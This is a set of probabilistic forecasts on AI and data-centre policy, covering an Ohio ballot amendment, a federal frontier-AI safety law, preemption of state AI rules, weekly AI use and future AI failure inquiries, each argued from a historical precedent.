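Ohio campaigners wanted a statewide vote in 2026 on an amendment banning data centres that use more than 25 megawatts, but did not collect the 413,487 signatures they needed by July. They are now aiming for November 2027. If the amendment reaches the ballot, there is about a 70 percent chance that no more than 56 percent will vote for it, at least 15 points below the 71 percent who told pollsters they wanted a temporary ban. The chance that it passes is much closer to 50 percent. The forecast is based on the 1976 votes on nuclear power. Local opponents had been stopping individual plants for years, but strict limits on reactors lost in all seven states that voted on them, including Ohio. Industries fight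 a statewide measure much harder than a village one, and most of the voters don't live near a site.

If no AI incident kills a large number of people before 30 June 2027, there is about an 80 percent chance that the president will not have signed a law setting safety requirements for the most advanced models by that date. Hashim expects a bill stronger than the FRONTIER Act to pass in the first few months of 2027. But the Communications Decency Act took a year from introduction to signature, even with the support of 84 senators, a frightening magazine cover and hardly any organised opposition in Congress. An AI bill has to get past a divided majority party and a president who was recently calling the whole subject a conspiracy.

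If Congress passes a law of this kind by 31 December 2027, there is about a two in three chance that it will block at least some state laws on AI safety, even though none of the three current bills would override stronger state laws. The precedent is Vermont's requirement to label genetically modified food, because food companies ended up backing a national standard that overrode it. California's proposed monitors and shutdowns would give AI companies the same reason to back a national standard, and the White House has already asked for something similar. The forecast is wrong if a signed law leaves every state's AI safety rules in force.

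If polls in 2027 still find that most Americans see a serious danger from AI, there is about a 90 percent chance that the share of adults who use it every week will be higher in December 2027 than in December 2026. Facebook followed this pattern after 2018, and AI is harder to avoid at work than Facebook was. A fall in weekly use, in a survey that asked the same question both times, would refute the prediction and suggest that distrust had started to change people's habits as well as their opinions.

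If an AI failure leads to an official inquiry in the United States, Britain or Australia that publishes its findings by 31 December 2028, there is about an 85 percent chance that the findings will show that someone at the developer or the operator had described the fault beforehand. Specialists had known of the danger before both Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. AI companies test their models constantly and keep written records of what goes wrong, so an earlier warning is even more likely to exist and easier to find. The forecast would be wrong if an inquiry with full access to the company's records looked for an earlier warning and found none.
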